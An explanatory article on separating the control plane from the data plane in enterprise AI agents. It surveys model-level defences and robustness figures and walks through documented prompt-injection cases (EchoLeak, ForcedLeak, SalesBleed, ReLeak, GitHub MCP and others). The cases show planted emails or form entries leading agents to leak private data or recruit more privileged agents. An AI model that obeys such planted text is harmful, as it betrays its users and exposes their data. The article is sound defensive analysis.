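# Separating the control plane from the data plane in enterprise AI agents

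## What are the control plane and the data plane of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A company might connect one to its mailboxes, customer database and ticketing system so that it can issue a refund or send an email when someone types a request. The agent's *control plane* is whatever decides which actions it takes and which it may take. Its *data plane* is the content it reads, transforms and passes on while carrying out those decisions, such as emails, database rows and web pages. Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* makes nearly the same distinction, between the actions an agent can authorize and the content it processes. It argues that current agents conflate the two, so a web page can steer what the agent does.

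Software vendors also sell what they call an agent control plane, but they use the term for a management layer. Microsoft (2025) launched Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents", with a registry of a company's agents, access control, visualization, interoperability and security. At the general release in May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described using it to find unmanaged agents on employees' machines and list those running on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Such a layer can matter for security, since an administrator may use it to block an agent or narrow its access. But a company can register and monitor every agent it has while the text of an incoming email still determines what one of them does next. From here on, "control plane" is used only in the security sense.

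### Routers and telephones

The vocabulary comes from computer networks. A router receives packets, each with a header that names a destination address, and has to send every packet out through the right connection. It looks the address up in a forwarding table. Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), in *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, assign the two halves of this job to two planes. The control plane works out how packets should travel, from the layout of the network and from outside service requests, and adjusts the forwarding tables to match. The forwarding plane, better known as the data plane, handles packets by those tables: it forwards them, drops them or changes them. (They also describe a management plane, which monitors, configures and maintains devices. Agent 365 is closer to that.)

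The comparison is useful because influence runs mostly from the control plane to the data plane. The address in a packet's header selects a row of the table, which affects what happens to that packet, but a packet passing through cannot add a row or change where an existing one points. Routers learn new routes from their neighbours through separate routing protocols, which the control plane handles.

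Switches in the telephone network of the 1960s took their commands as tones on the line that carried callers' voices, so anyone who could make the right tone could give a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls, and that the hacker John Draper found a plastic whistle in a cereal box that produced it. Other callers faked the sound of coins dropping, or the tones that repair equipment used. AT&T could sometimes change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but this class of attack remained possible because commands and voices still shared a channel. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, ended it by moving the commands to a separate channel, where whistling had no effect. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses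 Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, also compare LLM agents to the telephone network, but they caution that this is an analogy and make no claim about why engineers designed the new system.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, argue that language models separate control from data less well than old telephone networks did. By their account, telephone engineers at one stage moved control tones to frequencies that speech did not reach, so a conversation could no longer trigger the switch by accident, although a caller could still forge a tone on purpose. A model's prompt lacks even this partial separation, because instructions and data arrive as words in the same stream. The obvious remedy would be a second input channel, the only one from which the model would take instructions, but Hines and colleagues saw no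 straightforward way to build one into common architectures. This difficulty explains the interest in separating the planes outside the model, in the software that runs it.

### The agent loop

How that software works is easiest to see with a case. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, imagine an office worker who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about the progress of a project and send the summary to the worker's manager. Suppose the agent has one tool that reads the mailbox and another that sends email. The run goes like this:

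1. The developer's *system message* opens the conversation with standing guidance on how the agent should behave. Descriptions of the available tools and their parameters go into the prompt as well.
2. The *user message* adds the task: summarise the project emails, send the summary to my manager.
3. The software passes all of this to the model, which returns either an answer in prose or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it returns a request to read the recent emails.
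4. The software runs the function. It does not have to. The model has only produced text, and the application decides whether anything happens as a result.
5. The software appends the result, which is the full text of the emails, to the conversation history as a *tool message*.
6. The software sends the whole history back to the model, now longer by several emails. The model returns its next tool call, a request to send the manager a message with the summary in the body. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer for the user.

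Instructions and data merge at steps 5 and 6. Every message in the history carries a role: system, user, assistant (the model's own turns) or tool. Before each query, however, the software flattens the messages into a single string. The model then computes its next action from one sequence that contains the developer's guidance, the worker's request and the body of a stranger's email. The string still includes the role markers, but whether the model gives them due weight depends on its training, and nothing enforces it.

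The two tool calls in this run had the same permissions, but they therefore differ in who could write the text behind the model's decision. The model's context contained only text from the developer and the user before the call to read the mailbox, and it also included the mailbox's contents by the time of the call to send a message.

### Indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. It is *direct* when it arrives in the prompt the user submits, and *indirect* when an attacker plants it in material the agent will read later, such as the webpages, emails and documents that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) lists.

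In the project-email case, an outsider sends the worker an email that mentions the project and includes an instruction to send some other message to the outsider's address. The agent fetches this email along with the genuine updates, and the software appends it to the history. When the software next queries the model, the model returns a call to the sending tool with that address as the recipient, and the software executes the call. The outsider needs neither the worker's password nor access to the agent's code. Hines and colleagues describe the user in such an attack as an innocent bystander. The attacker's instructions run in the user's session, with the user's credentials.

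The planted text does not have to look hostile. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account is unremarkable when the account holder types it but an attack when it comes from a document. They also describe "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions that someone wrote for human readers with no ill intent. Whether an agent should act on a sentence therefore depends on who wrote it and what the user asked for, not only on its wording.

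An attack also does not have to contain an instruction. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the tools an agent calls or their order, from attacks on data flow, in which the agent performs exactly the steps the user intended but with a value the attacker supplied. For example, the agent may make a planned payment to the wrong bank account. The account number looks like data but determines where the money goes, which makes the two planes harder to separate. A workable approach is to treat some arguments of a tool call as part of the control plane. Costa and colleagues treat a message's recipient this way. Their system can require the recipient to come from a trusted context while allowing the body to draw on a web search.

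### Who trusts what

Any claim that a defence works depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what the defender trusts and what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the one they call standard in this literature. The defender trusts the system message and, with some reservations, whatever the user types. The attacker can write to at least one other source: retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files, email, the output of other agents, or memory saved from earlier sessions. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can keep refining the attack, but cannot reach the model's weights or the software layer that enforces the rules.

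*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) assumes an adversary who "controls content, not code" and cannot modify the agent framework, the tools or the policy. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also treats cryptographic keys and the underlying transport as trusted, and assumes that no attacker can forge a signature or reach a tool except through the interface that performs the checks. These are strong assumptions, and an agent with a second, unchecked route to the mail server would not meet them.

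Costa and colleagues list the model among the trusted components, while *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* places it outside the trust boundary, as an untrusted parser and planner. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Costa and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the model, which is compatible with distrusting its output once it has read hostile text. Their system also checks that output before any consequential action. The developer Simon Willison bluntly states the cautious position that anyone who gets text into the prompt should be treated as having complete control over what the model does next, including its tool calls.

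Instructions planted in the data an agent reads do not always succeed. Narisetty and colleagues tested a small open model without defences on a sample of simulated workplace tasks. The planted instructions succeeded in 58% of attempts in a Slack setting, 19% in banking and none in an office suite, where the agent mostly answered questions and ignored the rest. The assumption that they will succeed is more useful for design than for prediction, because a company cannot tell beforehand which email will work.

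Researchers disagree about whether to trust tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues do, but *SPA* treats them as a separate route for attack, because they are in the prompt from the start and a malicious one can bias the model's choice of tool before it has read any outside data. Which assumption suits a company probably depends on whether it writes its own tools or installs other people's. The reservation about users is similar, since a user who pastes in a stranger's text unintentionally gives that text the authority of an instruction. Someone has to decide which sources to trust, and *AGENTCAP* acknowledges that its mechanisms cannot compensate if that decision is wrong.

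### What separation asks for

Separating the planes requires that data cannot add actions or permissions. Data can still affect the agent's output, as it must when the agent summarizes emails. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a similar goal, in which a model could read untrusted content for information but the content could not change the model's goals, permissions or tool policies.

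Data can influence what an agent does without breaking the separation, much as a packet's address selects a row in a router's forwarding table. Costa and colleagues discuss a user who tells an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if there is one. The user's request specifies both outcomes, event or no event, and the emails only determine which one occurs. If an email could cause a third outcome, such as forwarding the mailbox, the separation would have failed. A strict design would not allow the emails even this limited influence. Costa and colleagues permit it by letting only a yes or no pass from the emails to the model that plans the next step.

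*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. This allows deliberate delegation. For example, a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe has authorized its steps, within the scope of that request, even though a stranger wrote them.

Applied to the project emails, the division comes out as follows.

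| Element | Plane | Why |
|---|---|---|
| System message and tool descriptions | Control | They set the agent's role and the tools it can call |
| The worker's request | Control | It fixes the actions: read, summarise, send |
| Rules on where the agent may send mail | Control | They set its permissions |
| The manager's address | Control | It decides who receives the message, so it must come from the worker or a trusted directory |
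| Subjects and bodies of the emails | Data | Outsiders can write them |
| The summary | Data | It derives from the emails and deserves no more trust than they do |
| The call that sends the summary | Both | The choice of tool and recipient is control; the body is data |

Under this division, the outsider's email serves only as material for the summary. It cannot cause a second message or change the recipient of the first, but it can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email might induce the model to write an empty summary, which the agent would then send to the right person with the right tool. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats this as a distinct problem, judgment manipulation, and its examples include an agent that scores a paper or ranks products. Such an agent has to read text that may have been written to sway it, and that text can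 bias the result even if it isn't phrased as a command.

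## Why can the model not keep instructions and data apart by itself?

The simplest place to separate the planes would be inside the model, so that it treated a stranger's email only as material to summarise, even if the email contained instructions. Developers found a reliable fix for a comparable flaw in database software, but that fix does not work for language models.

### SQL injection and its cure

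Many websites build database queries from what visitors type. These queries are written in SQL, which mixes commands with values such as names and dates. In the 2000s, many programs pasted the visitor's text straight into a query, and the database could not distinguish it from the developer's. A visitor could therefore rewrite the query by typing a fragment of SQL in place of a name. Narisetty and colleagues group this attack, called *SQL injection*, with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into memory that controls the program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a web page's code.

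Developers ended SQL injection with the *prepared statement*, or parameterised query, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious queries. The developer sends the database a query with a placeholder where the value will go. The database parses this template, which settles what the query does, and only then inserts the value. Nothing in the value can act as a command because the parsing is already over.

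| | Parameterised query | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer writes | `SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE customer = ?` | `Summarise this support ticket: {ticket}` |
| What the outsider supplies | A customer's name | The text of a ticket |
| When the two meet | After the database has parsed the query | Before the model has processed anything |
| What the outsider's text can do | Match a row or fail to match one | Influence anything the model produces |

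When software inserts data into a slot in a prompt template, the slot's boundaries are lost in the resulting text. A SQL parser can use the language's formal grammar to tell where a command ends and a value begins, but English has no such grammar. "Please forward this to accounts" can be an order, a quotation or a piece of news, depending on who wrote it and for whom.

A database also never has to understand the value. It can compare one customer's name with another as a string of characters. An agent that summarises a ticket has to interpret it, using the same network that interprets the developer's instructions. Developers have trained that network to follow instructions, and it tends to follow them wherever they appear. They cannot simply train it to ignore every instruction in the data, because users often want an agent to work through the steps in a document.

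### Marking, ranking, training and filtering

Model-level defences try to supply the missing boundary in other ways. The easiest is to mark the untrusted text. A developer can put it between delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and tell the model that everything between them is data. An attacker can write a closing delimiter too, so one of the spotlighting methods that Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024 spreads the mark through the whole text, for instance by placing a special character between the words. The mark then shows the source at every word, but the sentence that explains it to the model is also just text in the prompt.

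Role tags are harder to forge than typed labels. Early users of language models typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts, because a model given a bare question might continue with another question. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts how vendors later replaced these labels with formal tags that only the software inserts. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the *instruction hierarchy*, which trains the model to put the system message above the user, and the user above tool results, when their instructions conflict. This training does not guarantee that the model will follow the ranking. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in which known attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that every attack succeeds.

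StruQ, also from 2024, comes closest to imitating the prepared statement. The software takes the instruction and the data in separate slots, marks each slot with reserved tokens, and strips imitations of those tokens from the data. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data slot sometimes contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign, from an overlapping team, shows the model two answers to such a prompt, one that does the legitimate task and one that follows the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. In both cases the software separates the slots, but the model's tendency to ignore instructions in the data slot is learned from examples.

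A detector looks for signs of an injection without changing the main model. Some detectors are classifiers that read incoming text, while others, such as Attention Tracker, monitor the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Narisetty and colleagues report that Attention Tracker had a perfect score on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another collection. Wording alone is often weak evidence of an injection, because a planted instruction can look like an ordinary request. If the detector is itself a language model, planted text can manipulate it too.

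Nasr and colleagues, as summarised by Narisetty and colleagues, tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low failure rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows it is in use.

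### Building the distinction into the network

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the network itself. A language model begins by turning each *token*, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. In a standard model, the word "delete" gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger's email, and the later layers have to distinguish the two uses from context. ASIDE keeps the usual embedding for a token in an instruction but rotates it by 90 degrees for a token in data. It does this by taking the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a).

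The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and developers can apply it to an existing model and then fine-tune that model. The software around the model supplies the label. An email client, for example, would label every message body as data, and nothing in a message could change that label.

Zverev and colleagues tried this on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks, and compared the results with the same models using reserved tokens and an explanatory prompt. The attack success rates for indirect injection, averaged over the models, were as follows.

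| Test set | Reserved tokens and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of the standard kind | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of a different kind | 45% | 36% |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. On the two StruQ sets, Qwen3 8B dropped to about 8%, but Llama 2 7B did slightly worse on the last set with ASIDE than without it. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data instead of rotating them, scored almost the same as the baseline.

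Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. With ASIDE, it could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the start of processing. When the researchers gave planted instructions the unrotated embedding and changed nothing else, the model carried them out almost twice as often, so the rotation causes some of the model's resistance to such instructions.

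The classifier's perfect score shows that the network contained information about where each token came from, yet the model still followed planted instructions in 28% and 36% of attacks. A better architecture can make instructions and data easy to tell apart without guaranteeing that the model acts on the difference. The experiments also covered only single-turn prompts with fixed roles, whereas an agent's history grows with every tool call.

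### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues studied how models with ordinary role tags tell who is speaking. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its answer. The words were identical across roles, so a classifier trained on the model's internal activity could learn only what the tags contributed. They then ran the classifier on conversations whose tags they had changed.

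Ye and colleagues' first case was a short exchange about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed every tag, and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, even though the reasoning was then tagged as user text. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the tag, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

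For agents, the relevant conflict arises when text tagged as a tool result reads like a user's request. Ye and colleagues measured this in four open models with 200 real conversations. Despite the tag, the classifier gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

These readings also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, only the text around the planted command varied. Ye and colleagues sorted the attempts by how strongly the network represented the command as the user's, which they could measure before the model generated a word. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

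The same method suggests why long system messages become less effective, an effect other researchers had already observed. The network represents a passage less as system text the further it is from the start of the prompt, and inserting system tags does not change this.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injection mostly by recognising attacks like those in their training, and hardly at all by keeping track of sources. This explains why models score well on familiar attacks and poorly on new ones. Even when this defence works, a model that has learned to treat uploads as suspicious must treat the uploads its user asks for the same way, which shifts the decision about what is allowed from the user to the model.

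Press coverage made stronger claims than the paper. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*, which excerpts a report from MIT Technology Review, opens with the claim that language models cannot be made fully secure. It quotes Ye as seeing "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". The experiments do not show that it is unsolvable, and the paper leaves open the question of how design and training could produce a clean internal separation. The classifier results come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, smaller than the leading commercial ones. Ye and Cui told MIT Technology Review that they had since seen similar results on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

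### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Narisetty and colleagues give figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, from tests with the red-teaming company Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Reported attack success | If attempts were independent |
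|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The two columns are close at ten attempts but far apart at a hundred. The most natural explanation is that the targets differ in difficulty, so the weaker ones were compromised early and the stronger ones remained. Over the first ten attempts, the reported figures correspond to a success rate of about 4% per attempt against targets not yet compromised, which drops to about 0.65% over the next ninety. Any such variation in difficulty pulls the combined figure below the one that assumes independent attempts. But an attacker who kept trying versions of one idea would produce a similar pattern, so the three numbers are not enough to determine the cause.

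The single-attempt success rate of 4.7% understates the risk from a persistent attacker, who succeeded in 63% of the cases in this test within a hundred attempts, but compounding that rate would overstate the risk. Narisetty and colleagues write that the failure probability "climbs toward certainty under repetition", but 37% of the cases held for all hundred attempts, and we can't tell from the figures how many would have held for a thousand. A company would need to know whether its own agent is like the cases that held, which it can't learn from an average.

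Repeated attempts also made attacks more likely to succeed against the next model, Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports one test in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

### The figures for recent models

Later models do much better. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company now trains its models against. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of the usual robustness tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports 99.79% resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% resistance to its direct attacks.

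Both the training and this test use GPT-Red, so an outside test is probably more informative. Gray Swan's test used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models from the same family can differ a good deal. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which imply a failure rate almost fourteen times that of its sibling Astra. Indirect attacks are also consistently harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

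Among Anthropic's models, the large drop in successful prompt injections came with Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's system card, reports a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark and close to zero even after a hundred attempts, compared with about 18% for one attempt against Opus 4.6. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that read the card, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the new Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted.

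An outside comparison from May 2026 is less favourable to Google. Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6%, the highest of five models, and Opus 4.6 at 10.7%, the lowest.

| Test | Model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect attacks, per query | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's competition attacks, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
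| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0.41% |
| LivePI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable, because each test uses its own attacks and its own way of counting attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Newer versions are not always more robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found, and only partly repaired, regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to obtain forbidden help. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injections, but a company that relies on its model's resistance to either has reason to test again at each upgrade.

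Still, the improvement is large, and it prevents real incidents. At the rates in OpenAI's own test, a thousand attempts would have produced about 38 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol and about two against GPT-6 Astra. Attackers outside a laboratory may succeed less often. Willison describes a challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. The agent's prompt contained a few plain rules against acting on the content of emails. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, even though the same model did poorly in some of the tests above.

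Willison takes this as evidence that the labs' training works, but he would still not recommend deploying an agent in production where an injection could do irreversible damage. Narisetty and colleagues also see model-level defences as useful as one layer of protection, but say they cannot guarantee it. They quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

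## What has gone wrong in enterprise agents that mix the two?

Since May 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that text from an outsider can make a company's agent reveal private data. Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations rather than thefts, but they involved widely sold products. The vendors' fixes show which part of the problem each company chose to address.

### A public issue and a private repository

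GitHub hosts software projects in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Outsiders can open *issues* (bug reports or requests) on public repositories. GitHub also publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. A developer's agent can use this server to read issues and propose changes to code.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed the danger of giving one agent access to both public and private repositories. An outsider files an issue containing instructions on a developer's public repository. The developer's agent reads the issue, opens the private repositories and copies material from them into a *pull request* (a proposed change) on the public one, where anyone can read it.

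Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the attack, considered the problem architectural rather than a fault in the server's code, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*. A developer who checked every action before approving it could prevent the leak, but the researchers suspected many developers choose "always allow" instead.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories, which it described as a protection against prompt injection. The scan would stop an agent from pasting an access key into a public page. But the demonstration had leaked private information about the developer, which a credential scan isn't designed to detect. The scan also restricted only what the agent could send out, so the text of an issue could still direct the agent.

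### Two rounds of leaks from Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers a worker's questions from the company's emails, chats and files. It searches these sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. These passages can come from an email sent by a stranger.

Aim Labs used this route in EchoLeak, which it published on 11 June 2025 and described as the first *zero-click* AI vulnerability, meaning the victim does not have to open or click anything. The attacker sends the worker an email containing planted text. When the worker later asks Copilot a question that brings up the email, the text causes the model to write private data into a web address, and a request to that address delivers the data to the attacker's server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, any data in Copilot's context was exposed.

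In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that evaded two of Microsoft's defences, a model-level classifier meant to catch injected instructions and an output filter that removed outside links.

Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. The flaw's record in the public GCVE database, CVE-2025-32711, gives no version number for the affected product. Copilot runs as a hosted service, which makes it hard for outsiders to examine what a patch changed.

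Later attacks suggest that the patch did not change the basic arrangement. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found at Cato AI Labs. This is probably the most serious case of late 2026 that a vendor has confirmed by issuing patches, since one unread email put a worker's emails, chats and files at risk.

All three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot start with an email that Copilot retrieves during an ordinary request, but each sends data out by a different route. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the routes as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. It adds that a documented block on outbound traffic from the *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the code runs, failed. Microsoft patched the attacks on 17 September, 11 November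 and 15 November. A single fix at their shared starting point, the retrieved email, would have stopped all three at once, so the separate dates suggest that Microsoft blocked the routes one by one.

Cato knows of no affected customers. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year since they exposed a similar flaw.

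Other researchers had found more Copilot leaks in the meantime. The security company Varonis demonstrated Reprompt, a leak in the personal version that Microsoft patched in January 2026, and then SearchLeak, which targeted Enterprise Search in the company version. Both needed a single click from the victim. The Next Web notes that SearchLeak worked despite the additional guardrails the company version is supposed to enforce.

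### A web form that writes to the customer database

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce put a Web-to-Lead form on their website, where prospective customers can leave contact details and a message. Submissions go directly into the customer database, so anyone on the internet can add text that an agent will later read as part of a record.

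In September 2025, Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that began with this form. An employee's agent would process the new record, follow the instructions in it and send customer data to an outside address. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and regaining control of an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. The company said in a statement printed by the trade site Salesforce Ben that its patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

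A year later, Zenity Labs got around this control. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes its SalesBleed attack, which also planted instructions through the Web-to-Lead form and waited for an agent to process the record. This time the data left through the domain name system, which computers use to look up the address of a website, and the trusted-address control did not catch it. The researchers asked for company names and deal sizes in their test, but pointed out that they could have asked for anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts.

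Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, Salesforce finished closing the gap in its address control on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. The form still feeds outsiders' text into records that agents read. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) describes how a third group of researchers, Capsule Security, had also used public forms to attack Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors patched those flaws.

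### Agents that reach other agents

ServiceNow sells software for handling a company's internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can discover one another and share work. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how an attacker could exploit this by planting text that reaches an agent with few permissions. That agent then recruits one with more permissions, which carries out the harmful step. The attacker could copy out company data, change records and gain higher privileges (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features enabled.

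Aaron Costello of AppOmni said it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings. One of those defaults groups agents into teams whose members can find each other. AppOmni therefore recommended that customers require a person to supervise execution, disable the option that lets agents override that supervision, and isolate agents with different duties.

In October 2026, Zenity described AgentCorruption, a chain of flaws in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies run their own agents. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes how an injection made one publicly accessible agent fetch and reveal its own temporary cloud credentials. The default role attached to those credentials had read, write and delete access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. An attacker could download the other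 agents' code, read their private conversations and alter their long-term memory so that the hijacking would persist.

The planted text caused only the first part of this. The rest happened because a role gave one agent authority over all the others. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even if the injection had succeeded.

| Case and publication | Untrusted entry | Agent's authority | Exit or harmful step | Evidence of real victims | What changed |
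|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP, May 2025 | Issue on a public repository | The developer's access to private repositories | Public pull request | Demonstration only | GitHub scans calls involving public repositories for credentials |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Any data in Copilot's context | Web address containing the data | Demonstration; Microsoft says attackers took no sensitive data | Microsoft patched it in May 2025 |
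| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Web-to-Lead form | Customer records | Output to an outside address | Demonstration only | Salesforce enforced trusted addresses and re-secured a domain |
| ServiceNow, November 2025 | Text read by a low-privilege agent | Permissions of the agents it can recruit | Data copied out or records changed | Demonstration only | AppOmni advised customers to change settings |
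| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Web-to-Lead form | Record-search tool | Domain name lookups | Demonstration only | Salesforce closed the gap in its address control |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Email | Emails, chats and files | Image address, file link or code | Demonstration; Cato knows of no victims | Microsoft issued three patches |

### The lethal trifecta

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind most of these cases the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. When one agent has all three, whoever writes the instructions can get the data. Zenity's researchers reached much the same list, saying that any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images to users, and can query sensitive data "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

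A company can check for this combination without predicting what an attacker will write, because it needs only a list of the agent's sources, permissions and outputs. The pattern was also familiar well before ReLeak. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* described the June 2025 attack as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

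The trifecta is too narrow as a guide to harm in general because it describes only the theft of information. An agent that has no private data can still do damage if it can make payments or delete records. For such an agent, the third ingredient is the ability to take any consequential action.

Removing one of the three would prevent the theft, but many useful agents need all three. The agent that summarises project emails, for example, needs access to a private mailbox, text from strangers and a way to send messages. A company that wants to keep such an agent can separate the planes instead.

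None of the vendors' known repairs separated the control plane from the data plane. GitHub limited what an agent may send to public repositories, and Salesforce limited where Agentforce output may go. Microsoft's patches stopped particular attacks, but outside email still entered the same context as internal files. After each vendor's repairs, planted text could still influence the agent's next action.

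Restricting where an agent can send data is still worthwhile. Software outside the model enforces a list of permitted destinations, so it blocks all others however the attacker words the instruction. Vendors can also add such a list without redesigning the product. But the restriction has to cover every route by which data can leave. A product that displays images, saves files and runs code has several, and SalesBleed used one that Salesforce's control had missed.

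AppOmni's advice to isolate duties goes further than the other changes because it stops the agent that reads untrusted text from calling a more powerful one. Human supervision can also interrupt an attack, but only if people read what they approve, and Milanta and Beurer-Kellner doubted they would.

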